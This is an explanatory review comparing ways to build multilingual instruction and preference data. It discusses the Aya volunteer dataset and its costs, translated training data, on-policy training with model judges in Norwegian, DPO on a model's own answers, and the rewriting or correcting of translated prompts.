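Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of examples a volunteer edited, Q is the average rating of those edits, C is the number of examples the volunteer wrote, and T₊ / T is the share of these that other volunteers approved. Someone with 100 edits rated 4.5 on average and 200 new examples with 80 per cent approval would score 1.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 310. Edits that reviewers considered no improvement (a rating of 3) earned nothing. A perfect edit earned two points and a new example at most one, so the formula rewarded careful editing more than adding examples.

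### How unevenly people and languages contributed

Singh and colleagues hoped to cover 101 languages but included only those with at least 50 contributions. Sixty-five languages qualified, including a few that were not on the original list, such as Wolof. Malagasy has the most examples (14,597) and Kurdish the fewest (79). Asia supplied 58.8 per cent of contributions and Africa 27.4 per cent. Europe, Latin America and the rest of the world supplied only 13.8 per cent, although 42 of the 101 planned languages were European.

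Malagasy has little digital text, so a language's online presence evidently did not determine how much its speakers contributed. The organisers could not fully explain the regional differences, but suggested that spare time, attitudes to sharing data and opinions of existing technology may all have affected participation. A developer who relies on volunteers therefore can't decide in advance which languages will have enough data.

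In most languages, a few people did most of the work. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages the five most active volunteers did all the work. One person supplied all the Zulu examples, and another supplied all the Sindhi ones. Contributors were active on five days on average, mostly soon after joining.

A model trained on the Zulu examples would learn one person's phrasing, interests and mistakes as if they were those of all Zulu speakers. Peer review cannot correct this, because it relies on other contributors working in the same language. The examples for the 65 listed languages therefore differ greatly in how well they represent each language's speakers.

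### What volunteers get wrong

Many of the existing examples that volunteers saw had one-word answers, so the guidelines asked them to add detail and write full sentences. After editing, answers were 25 per cent longer on average, and those that volunteers had written themselves were 40 per cent longer. Answers also became longer after the organisers introduced the new score.

Longer answers are not necessarily better. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between an example's length and its approval rate, so length accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in approval. The correlation may also be partly circular, because the project had told the people judging the examples that good answers were detailed.

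The length of answers relative to their prompts varied widely between languages. Japanese answers were on average 31 per cent shorter than their prompts, while Yoruba answers were about 26 times as long as theirs. A model trained on both could learn to be brief in Japanese and long-winded in Yoruba, more because of a few contributors than because of either language.

Some volunteers misunderstood the task. One person with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic used part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, without any instruction. Such examples train a model to continue a text, which it can already do after pre-training. This person's contributions make up 1.8 per cent of the dataset.

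Contributors were also unrepresentative of speakers of their languages. More than two-thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68 per cent were men. The Malay examples include no regional dialects from Malaysia, and Singh and colleagues warn that the French ones might cover France in depth but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. Some contributors were not native speakers, including 95 of the 130 who wrote in English.

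Levels of formality varied too, because the organisers let each volunteer decide how to address the user. They told volunteers who were unsure to imagine the voice they would expect a language model to have. This rule is sensible for consistency, but some native answers may reflect what people had seen of chatbots rather than how they would answer each other.

The guidelines prohibited examples generated by a language model, but Singh and colleagues describe no check for them, and the review criteria were unlikely to expose them. Reviewers looked for correct grammar, clear prompts and detailed answers, all of which a chatbot can supply in a widely spoken language. Volunteers could also earn points and prizes for contributing many examples, which made it tempting to use a chatbot. A volunteer could also have put an English question through an online translator, and the result would have entered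 the dataset as native text.

How often this happened is unknown. The organisers held online sessions where volunteers wrote examples together, which makes cheating less likely, but they could also work alone at any time. Payment does not remove the problem, because people paid per example have a similar reason to save time. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on a ban on language models when they collected judgements from recruited annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference.

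Despite these faults, volunteers gave the new examples 81 per cent approval, compared with about 50 per cent for xP3, whose examples came from templates, and more than 50 per cent for each of the machine-translated datasets. The volunteers thus rated the new examples clearly higher, but they were judging their own project's work.

### The Aya Collection

Singh and colleagues also released the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 times as many examples as the Aya Dataset. To build it, the team used templates to turn 44 existing datasets into instruction data and translated 19 datasets by machine.

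A template is a sentence with gaps. For example, a fluent speaker might write one request for a news article to match a headline. A program then inserts each headline from a dataset into the request and uses the corresponding article as the answer. One person can produce thousands of examples this way, but all of them make the same request in nearly the same words.

Templated examples can be made from native text. The collection includes recipes, jokes, poems and riddles in Telugu, for instance. Such datasets can add native text at little cost if suitable text already exists, which is more often true of news and encyclopaedia articles than of personal advice.

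The translated part took even less human work per example. The team used NLLB to translate the same 19 datasets into 101 languages, so much of the large total is the same content in different languages. NLLB's scores on a standard test, which measures the overlap in characters and words with reference translations, ranged from 10.9 to 69.6 depending on the language, averaging 48.2. The researchers also had to discard its output for two combinations of language and script.

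The answers are not always useful for training an assistant. Singh and colleagues set out to exclude datasets with one-word answers, yet the answers in two of the translated datasets average six and seven characters. *Aya Model* (2024) describes an assistant trained partly on this collection. Its developers kept 18.9 million examples in 51 languages from the templated part, after removing those that overlapped with their tests or were in languages they did not train on.

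### What the volunteers' work cost

Volunteers are unpaid, but their work still takes time. Singh and colleagues report only some of the project's costs.

| Cost | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Number of contributors and contributions, days of activity | Hours of work |
| Coordination | Six regional leads, 84 ambassadors, several series of meetings | Hours, salaries, price of building the website |
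| Review | Rating method, number of published edits | Time spent, share of examples that nobody checked |
| Delay | About a year, with interruptions in some countries | What a faster project would have cost |
| Thin coverage | Number of examples and contributors per language | What it would take to bring each language up to a useful size |

Volunteers wrote 138,844 examples from scratch. Assuming each took five to ten minutes, the writing took between 11,600 and 23,100 hours. Singh and colleagues paid the professional annotators who corrected their translated test prompts 30 Canadian dollars an hour. At that rate, the volunteers' writing would have cost between 350,000 and 690,000 Canadian dollars. This estimate leaves out editing, reviewing and recruiting.

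Coordination also took regular work. Regional leads and ambassadors met every week, as did new contributors, who learned the task from good and bad examples. The regional leads also met every two weeks, and there were monthly technical meetings and working sessions for single languages. Most of these people were volunteers too, so the project relied on unpaid work for management as well as writing.

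Sending thank-you gifts to volunteers was difficult in some countries. Sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars, and no carrier the organisers tried could deliver to Somalia or Yemen. Conflict also cut off contributions. The Burmese effort began with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The project's ambassador for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict.

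The paid corrections give some idea of the cost of improving translations instead. For each of six languages, three or four annotators worked on the same 200 prompts, with one person editing each prompt and another checking the edit. They changed 41.0 per cent of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5 per cent in Russian. The amount of rewriting differed more, with 37 word edits per 100 words of final text in Russian and fewer than 6 in French, although the French editors changed nearly as many prompts. Some of this difference may reflect how strict the editors were rather than the quality of the translations. In every language, people had to read all 200 prompts to find the ones that needed work.

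### Other ways to organise the work

OpenAssistant, from which Chen and colleagues took their test questions, also relied on volunteers, who wrote both the prompts and the answers. According to Singh and colleagues, more than 13,500 people produced over 10,000 conversations, 42.8 per cent of them in English. The project did not explicitly aim to cover many languages. In the Aya Dataset, which did, English makes up only 2 per cent. Without such an aim, volunteers evidently tend to write in the languages that already have the most data.

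Developers of preference data have more often recruited annotators. The table compares four collections with the Norwegian fluency ratings in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. Five research assistants made those ratings by judging the output of three models.

| Collection | People | Result | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 2,007 volunteers | 204,114 examples | 102 examples |
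| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | Over 10,000 conversations | Less than one conversation |
| INDOPREF | Two groups of native speakers | 4,099 preference pairs | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 recruited annotators | 40,476 samples, each judged by 3 to 5 people | About 19 to 32 judgements |
| Norwegian ratings | 5 hired native speakers | 300 pairs, each judged by all 5 | 300 judgements |

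These results are hard to compare directly because the examples take different amounts of work. An example in the Aya Dataset may be a question and a short answer, while an OpenAssistant conversation can have many turns. A preference pair needs no writing if a model supplies the answers, but someone has to read both answers.

Task design also affects how much data an hour of work produces. The five answers to each INDOPREF prompt can form ten pairs, so the 522 prompts could have yielded 5,220 pairs. Wiyono and colleagues obtained 4,099, or 79 per cent, and ties may account for the rest. Their annotators read five answers to produce up to ten pairs, whereas ten separate comparisons would have required reading twenty. But each answer appears in four of the ten pairs, so misjudging one answer can make four labels wrong. The main text of the INDOPREF paper does not give the number of annotators,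 their hours or their pay.

Wang and colleagues put far more work into each pair. They kept only three judgements per sample, so when five people judged a sample, two of their judgements went unused. Annotators could also search the internet to check facts. The team had to recruit over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, so it left management to two companies.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low quality of OpenAssistant partly to limited quality controls. They were presenting a competing dataset, but the Aya project supports their view that checking is a substantial part of the work. Paid and volunteer contributions both need checking. Recruiting contributors, though, gives an organiser more control over who takes part and how many people judge each example, which would have helped with Zulu and Sindhi.

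Another option is a short campaign that asks little of each speaker. In the two-week Basque study described earlier, speakers gave fewer than eight judgements each on average. This approach avoids depending on a few enthusiasts, but the organiser has to reach many speakers, which is hard in a small or scattered community.

### An estimate for 10,000 preference pairs

The Norwegian ratings allow a rough estimate of the hours needed for native preference data. Each of the five assistants took about 15 to 20 hours for 300 comparisons, which is three to four minutes for each. If three people judged each of 10,000 pairs at that pace, the time required would be

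10,000 × 3 × (3 to 4 minutes) = 1,500 to 2,000 hours,

or roughly a year's full-time work for one person. With five judges for each pair, it would be 2,500 to 3,300 hours.

Singh and colleagues paid 30 Canadian dollars an hour for corrections. At that rate, three judgements for each of 10,000 pairs would cost 45,000 to 60,000 Canadian dollars. This is about 33,000 to 44,000 US dollars, or $3.30 to $4.40 a pair, assuming an exchange rate of 1.37 Canadian dollars to the US dollar.

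For comparison, a developer could translate 10,000 existing English pairs and keep their labels. In the general English part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the prompt and any earlier conversation average 2,545 characters and each of the two answers averages 1,734, so a pair has about 6,000 characters and 10,000 pairs have about 60 million. Commercial translation services usually charge by the character. At an assumed $20 per million, the translation would cost about $1,200, or 12 cents a pair.

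This assumed price is consistent with what the developers of Bactrian-X paid Google, about $10,000 to translate 67,000 prompts into 51 languages. At $20 per million characters, that sum would pay for about 146 characters per prompt, a plausible length for short instructions. Prices may have changed since 2023, but even at $100 per million characters, translation would cost $6,000, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for native judgements.

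The estimate of the hours could be too high or too low. The Norwegian researchers chose prompts with long answers, which take longer to read than average ones. But their assistants judged only fluency, and deciding which answer is more accurate or helpful may take much longer, especially if annotators check facts and explain their choices. Each answer also appeared in two of the 300 comparisons, and annotators would probably be slower if both answers in every pair were new to them.

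The cost in money is even less certain, because wages differ between countries and a rate that attracts enough annotators in one place may attract none in another. The estimate also excludes the cost of writing prompts, generating answers, recruiting and training annotators, and replacing unusable judgements. For a language with few speakers online, finding three suitable annotators may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

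Translation looks cheap partly because someone has already paid for the English labels. If English judgements cost the same as native ones, a first dataset of 10,000 pairs would cost $33,000 to $44,000 in any language. Reusing that dataset by translating it into 20 languages would add about $24,000, while collecting new judgements in each language would cost $660,000 to $880,000 in total. Translation saves much less for a developer who serves only one language and has no English labels to reuse.

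For $1,200, translation gives the developer labels inherited from the original data. In the study by Gureja and colleagues, native speakers disagreed with 13 to 20 per cent of such labels before filtering. Having native speakers judge only the pairs where disagreement is most likely, such as those that depend on humour or tone, would be much cheaper than having them judge every pair. If these made up a tenth of the 10,000 pairs, three judgements of each would take 150 to 200 hours and cost about $3,300 to $4,400. This would correct many of the labels that matter most, but the answers would still be translations.

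## Methods that avoid both translated answers and large native datasets

A developer can avoid translated answers by having the model write its own in the target language and having another model score them. In this approach, called on-policy training, the answers come from the model at its current stage of training, not from a fixed dataset. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* compares on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers translated into Norwegian, and native speakers judged the results.

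### Three stages of training in Norwegian

The University of Oslo researchers argue that a model learns to write fluently in pre-training and keeps this ability if later training contains no unnatural text. They therefore started from NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model made by further pre-training the multilingual model Mistral Nemo on Norwegian.

In the second stage, the model was taught to respond to prompts with a single pass through 1,000 hand-picked English examples. The researchers kept this stage to 31 training steps so that the model would not lose its ability in Norwegian. Afterwards, it still tended to answer short Norwegian prompts in English.

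The third stage, on-policy training, used prompts from No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 English examples with answers written by people. The researchers machine-translated the prompts into Norwegian. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The judge, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, received each answer along with the original English one for reference, wrote an assessment in English and gave a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, but not fluency as such. An answer in English could score at most 2.

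The scores for the eight answers to a prompt, r₁ to r₈, have an average m and a standard deviation s. Each answer yᵢ receives the weight Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s, and the training loss for the prompt x is

L = −(1/N) Σ Aᵢ log P(yᵢ | x),

where N is the total number of tokens in the eight answers. Suppose the scores are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.3, so the best answer has a weight of about 1.5 and becomes more probable. The worst has a weight of about −1.5 and becomes less probable. As in RLHF, a small penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

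SFT on translated data lowers nearly the same expression, but there a translation system wrote the answers.

### Why the judge can write poor Norwegian

The judge writes its assessments in English and only its scores are used, so its own Norwegian never enters the training data. Only the differences between the scores affect the model, so an error that shifts all eight equally has no effect. If the judge took two points off every answer, the average would also fall by two and the weights would stay the same. If all eight answers are fluent, the model learns from a fluent answer whichever one the judge scores highest. The judge does have to understand Norwegian well enough to compare answers, but this is easier than writing it.

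A judge could still make the trained model less fluent if it rated answers higher for following English phrasing more closely. The researchers checked for this by repeating the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100, the judges' own Norwegian scored between 39.0 (Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters) and 84.2 (Llama 3.3 with 70 billion). The models trained with these judges all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.067.

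With only eight judges, the correlation is weak evidence, since the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7. The narrow range of the trained models' scores is more convincing. For example, the judge that scored 39.0 produced a model that scored 93.1. However, all eight judges correctly answered at least 86 per cent of the questions in a Norwegian reading test, so the experiment can't show what happens in a language that the judge understands poorly.

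### What native readers preferred

For comparison, the researchers took the same checkpoint, from after the brief English stage, and trained it with SFT on the same prompts and translations of the No Robots answers. The translations came from Tower+ 72B, which they considered the best open-weight system for Norwegian. They also included Mistral Nemo, the judge, in the comparison to see whether the trained model could surpass it.

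Each model answered 100 prompts from Norwegian writers. Five students, all native speakers, compared the answers in pairs and judged only the language. Their guidelines included looking for translationese such as *gjøre en forskjell*, a literal version of "make a difference". In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Wins against translated SFT (%) | Wins against Mistral Nemo (%) | Automatic fluency score |
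|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 67.5 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Translated SFT | – | 87.5 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12.5 | – | 65.3 |

About a third of the comparisons between the on-policy model and the model trained on translated data were ties, so the 67.5 per cent corresponds to about 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses for the on-policy model. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points, so readers clearly preferred the on-policy model overall, but they did not find its answer more fluent in about half of the cases. Both models were far more fluent than Mistral Nemo, so Norwegian pre-training mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

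The remaining difference came mostly from occasional translationese. At one point during training, the SFT model began a description of the Eurovision Song Contest with *Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest...* ("First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is..."). This is a standard opening in English, but the researchers call it almost ungrammatical in Norwegian. A later version wrote that countries compete *på en natt i mai* ("on a night in May"), where Norwegian needs no preposition. A version between these two gave a natural-sounding answer to the same prompt.

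The readers ignored whether an answer was correct or helpful, so their judgements do not show which model was the better assistant.

### How much translated text does harm, and whether better translation helps

Kunz's Swedish experiments had no alternative to translated SFT for comparison, while the Norwegian study also varied how much translated text a model saw. When the researchers translated the 1,000 second-stage examples into Norwegian and kept the on-policy training the same, the final fluency score was 91.0, compared with 94.2 for the English originals. Training on the English examples four times instead of once lowered the score to 92.8. Translating the examples therefore reduced fluency more than repeating the English ones did, and the on-policy training did not reverse the loss. The researchers don't report repeated runs, but the 3.2-point difference is larger than the full range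 of scores among the models trained with different judges.

They also translated the No Robots data with other systems and trained a model on each version.

| Translation system | Parameters (billions) | Fluency after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 | 82.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 | 68.2 |

Replacing the worst system with the best gained 17.5 points but still left the model 6.5 points below the on-policy one. None of these systems is a current frontier model, so a better one might close more of the gap.

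The automatic scores should be read with some caution. The scorer is a copy of NorMistral trained to prefer corrected sentences to learners' originals, and Norwegian sentences to round-trip translations of them by OPUS systems. It may therefore be particularly sensitive to the errors of OPUS, and the 68.2 may exaggerate how bad that model was. The scorer also shares its pre-training with the models it scores.

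Where the readers had a clear preference, the scorer's choice matched theirs in 85.5 per cent of cases, slightly more often than individual readers agreed with the group's verdict (83.2 per cent). But two-thirds of all comparisons involved Mistral Nemo, whose faults were easy to see, so the scorer may be less reliable when both texts are good. The main result does not depend on the scorer, because the readers reached the same ranking.

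### Where the Norwegian result may not apply

On-policy training preserved the model's fluency in Norwegian but did not improve it. The fluency score rose from 87.5 to about 93 early in the third stage, but only because the model stopped answering in English. The score then stayed level over about 60,000 prompts. A model that writes stilted Latvian before this stage would probably still do so afterwards, since all eight of its answers to each prompt would be stilted. The method therefore requires a language with enough native text for good pre-training. Norwegian has enough with only about five million speakers, but many languages with more speakers have less text.

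The prompts were also translations. The model did not learn to reproduce them, but English-speaking authors had chosen their subjects. A model trained this way should write about Norwegian tax or school exams in natural Norwegian, but its training does not cover either subject.

The reward does take manners into account, but hardly local ones. The judge's instructions call for casual, polite and friendly Norwegian, and the judge compares every answer with an English one. One example in the instructions gives 9 points out of 10 to an answer about pasta carbonara that opens with *Flotte spørsmål!* ("Great questions!"), as the English reference answer does. Because the judge rewards what an answer does as well as how accurate it is, an on-policy model can learn an English habit, such as praising the question, in flawless Norwegian. The readers had no instructions to look for such habits and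 could not penalise them.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the on-policy model learned from its own answers and a score, while the other model learned from translated answers without a score. SFT on the model's own best answers would have separated the two effects. So would SFT on native Norwegian answers, but the researchers had no such dataset. A few thousand good native examples might have done as well as on-policy training, or better.

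On-policy training also needs more computing power than SFT. Each step required 1,024 new answers and as many judgements, and the judges used most of the hardware.

### Preference pairs from a model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested the missing comparison in seven European languages but did not measure fluency. They used a translation model to translate 20,000 English examples into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two existing assistants, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and a 3-billion-parameter model from Cohere's Aya family, then wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, for a total of 1.28 million answers per language.

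A reward model built on a multilingual base model, but trained only on English preferences, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one scoring closest to μ − 2σ, where μ is the mean score for the prompt and σ the standard deviation. Earlier research in English had found that such an answer works better than the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then trained each assistant on its own pairs with DPO.

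Unlike the Norwegian model, the assistants wrote all their answers before training began, so the pairs reflect what a model would have written at the start rather than as it changes during training.

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the translated answers and with SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answer. The table shows how EuroLLM's average score on EuroEval, a collection of European language tests, changed after training on all seven languages together. The English examples were not translated.

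| Language | Score before | SFT on translated answers | SFT on its own best answers | DPO on pairs of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −8.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −6.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| English | 56.8 | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| French | 52.2 | −6.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| German | 47.4 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −9.9 | +5.0 | −1.3 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −4.8 | −2.1 | +0.9 |

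SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM's scores by an average of 6.3 points, while SFT on the model's own answers did not lower them on average. Both runs used the same training method and settings, so the source of the answers must have caused the difference. DPO raised scores by an average of 0.4 points.

The smaller model does not fit this explanation. It lost about 7.5 points on average whether SFT used the translated answers or its own, so something about SFT itself must have caused the loss. The learning rate is a likely cause, since it was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, and lower rates had limited the harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments. With DPO, the smaller model's scores barely changed. They rose in seven of 14 settings according to the results table (the text of the paper gives 11), and never by more than 0.6 points.

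Translation was also only part of the problem for EuroLLM. In runs on a single language, SFT on translated answers lowered the scores in the six languages by an average of 3.6 points, but SFT on the English originals also lowered them, by 1.8. A carefully trained assistant apparently gets worse when it is trained to imitate almost any other source.

The effect on longer answers was clearer. A language model used as a judge compared EuroLLM's answers to difficult prompts before and after DPO. After a correction for length, it rated the new answers higher in 53.8 per cent of cases in Danish and up to 58.4 per cent in Dutch. A second judge also rated EuroLLM's new answers higher in every language, by smaller margins, but it rated the smaller model's old answers higher in Danish and English. The method also improved EuroLLM's answers in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, for which the researchers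 trained separate versions.

To test whether a model needs to be trained on its own answers, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on pairs written by the smaller model. The average gain on EuroEval was 0.2 points instead of 0.4, and they conclude that the answers have to come from the model itself. But the smaller model was also worse at writing, and the difference in gains is tiny, so this experiment can't show whether the source of the answers mattered or only their quality.

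Zhang and colleagues also tried generating new answers during training, as in the Norwegian study. In Danish, the only language they tested, this did not improve on the original model, while the fixed pairs gained about 0.6 points. This need not contradict the Norwegian result, because the Oslo team was turning a base model into an assistant and measured its fluency, whereas EuroLLM was already an assistant and the Danish tests mainly measured comprehension and knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had also reduced the number of answers per prompt to 16, and they regard the comparison as only suggestive.

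No human read the answers in *CROCO*. We can expect the method to add little translationese, because the model never imitates a translation, but any that EuroLLM had already learned would remain unless the reward model penalised it. The reward model applies English readers' preferences to new answers. This is less risky here than with subtle pairs, because the gap of two standard deviations between paired answers is large and many rejected answers were bad. For example, one rejected answer to a question about a drain plug was about self-driving cars, which Danish and American readers would both reject.

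### Rewriting the translated prompts

Both methods leave the translated prompts unchanged. Mora and colleagues instead had Gemma 3 rewrite them, producing the natural and culturally adapted versions described earlier and a third version with harder tasks.

One user asked about the difference between Thai ginger and regular ginger. In the natural German version, regular ginger became "the ginger that one normally knows", and in the adapted version, the ginger usually sold in shops "in this country". The difficult version required an essay of at least 500 words on botany, cultivation, cooking and medicine, with a table and at least three scientific sources. Few users would ask for that, but such prompts produce long and demanding answers for a model to learn from.

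The table compares models trained on each version with the one trained on plain translations. In the first three columns, a language model chose between the two models' answers.

| Training prompts | Preferred in creative writing (%) | Judged more natural in creative writing (%) | Preferred on difficult user prompts (%) | Local exams, Include44 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | – | – | – | 47.0 |
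| Natural wording | 63.8 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 46.9 |
| Cultural adaptation | 66.1 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Greater difficulty | 64.6 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 51.2 |
| Half adapted, half difficult | 66.9 | 66.6 | 67.7 | 51.8 |

The model trained on difficult prompts produced more natural writing than any other, including the one trained on prompts with natural wording alone. The answers to difficult prompts averaged 5,322 characters, compared with 2,451 for plain translations, so this model was trained on more than twice as much text in the target languages. The extra text may have helped as much as the difficulty.

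The English results cast even more doubt on these gains. None of the rewritten prompts were in English, and the rest of the training data was the same for every model. Yet on difficult English prompts, the judge preferred the model trained on natural wording in 80.0 per cent of comparisons, while no other language exceeded 60.0. Cultural adaptation also raised the English score on the Global-MMLU exam from 60.5 to 66.5 per cent, slightly more than the average gain in the other six languages. Prompts adapted to Spain or Latvia can hardly have taught the model much about an English exam. Either the rewriting improved the data in some general way, or the model trained on plain translations was unusually weak by chance. Either way, the gains in other languages overstate what local wording and content contributed.

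A small human evaluation supported the overall result. On 80 creative-writing prompts in German and Spanish, readers tended to prefer the model trained on the mixture in the last row. When they preferred it, they most often criticised the other model's grammar (23 times) and fluency (19 times).

The method works less well where the models are weak in the language. Rewriting prompts to sound more natural lowered the maths score from 35.0 to 29.5 per cent in Welsh and from 29.5 to 26.5 per cent in Basque. Gemma 3 probably introduced errors when it rewrote prompts in these languages. Cultural adaptation raised the scores well above their original levels, to 45.6 per cent in Welsh and 37.6 per cent in Basque.

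Rewriting can also impose its own style. Gemma 3's instructions for natural wording were to match the formality of the original and to prefer an informal tone if in doubt. English prompts often don't indicate how formal they are, so this rule probably determined whether thousands of prompts in all 12 languages used formal or informal address. A German speaker and a Lithuanian speaker might not have made the same choice.

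### People correcting machine translations

People can also correct the translated answers before using them to train a model. This takes less work than writing new answers if the translation is good, and an editor who knows the purpose of the data can fix more than grammar. In the Norwegian examples, an editor would delete the preposition in *på en natt i mai* and reword the opening about 1956.

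Editors are less likely to change correct sentences that follow an overused English pattern, or to replace a question about Thanksgiving unless their instructions allow it. No study described here compares copies of the same model trained on raw and corrected translations, so it is unknown how much correction helps an assistant.

Corrections can also improve the translation system, which a developer can then use on any amount of text. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the system that translated the Norwegian answers. Professional linguists had corrected an earlier version's translations, and the researchers used each correction as the preferred answer and the uncorrected translation as the rejected one. They also added cases in which linguists had chosen between two translations. Ordinary DPO brought little or no improvement in translation quality, so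 they used a weighted variant.

The corrections were only one of several sources of preference data, so the quality of Tower+ does not show how much they contributed. In the Norwegian experiment, a model trained on translations from such a system was more fluent than models trained on the output of any of the other four systems, but less fluent than one trained on-policy.

Correction is more affordable when the dataset is small. If an editor needs five to ten minutes for a long answer, correcting the 10,000 answers in No Robots would take 830 to 1,670 hours. The second stage of the Norwegian method needs only 1,000 examples. Correcting them would take 83 to 167 hours and cost about 20,000 to 39,000 kroner at the 236 kroner an hour that the Oslo researchers paid their readers.

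For such a small set, it may be better to have native speakers write the answers from scratch, because even 1,000 uncorrected translations detectably affected the final model. English examples had no such effect and cost nothing, so fluency alone would not justify paying for native ones. Native examples could, however, teach the model how to address people or turn down a request before on-policy training begins. Later preference training can undo these conventions, as it did in the Polish project, so the judge would have to reward them too.

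### Which damage each method removes

The table shows what each method does about the four kinds of damage. Some entries follow from how a method works and have not been measured.

| Method | Phrasing | Content | Norms | Labels | Native input still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | Avoids most new translationese, according to native readers | Keeps English subjects | Depends on the judge's instructions and English reference answers | New scores for the model's own answers, from a model | A large amount of text for pre-training, readers to check the result |
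| DPO on a model's own answers | Should avoid new translationese, but nobody measured it | Keeps English subjects | Applies English readers' preferences | New scores, from a model trained on English preferences | Text for pre-training, readers to check the result |
| Rewriting prompts | Some improvement, limited by the model that writes the answers | Replaces some foreign references | May impose one tone on every language | None involved | Speakers to check the rewritten prompts and the answers |
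| Human correction of translations | Removes visible errors, but probably not overused constructions | Unchanged unless editors may replace the task | Can correct forms of address and tone | Unchanged unless editors judge the pairs again | An editor for every example |

A developer could combine these methods because they address different parts of the data. On-policy training needs prompts but no answers, and prompts are much shorter than answers. In the data of Mora and colleagues, translated prompts averaged 406 characters and their answers six times as many. Native speakers could therefore write the prompts, which would supply local subjects, and the model would write the answers. Translated answers can serve as rejected examples in preference training. If a developer has only translations, a lower learning rate or a mixture of languages can limit the damage from training on them.

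Native speakers could also write the judge's instructions, which are only a few pages long but affect every score. A Japanese version could reward indirect refusals, and a Norwegian version could reward answers that leave out *Flotte spørsmål!* ("Great questions!"). It is unclear whether a judge trained mostly on English would apply such rules consistently, so native readers would have to check its scores on a sample of answers.
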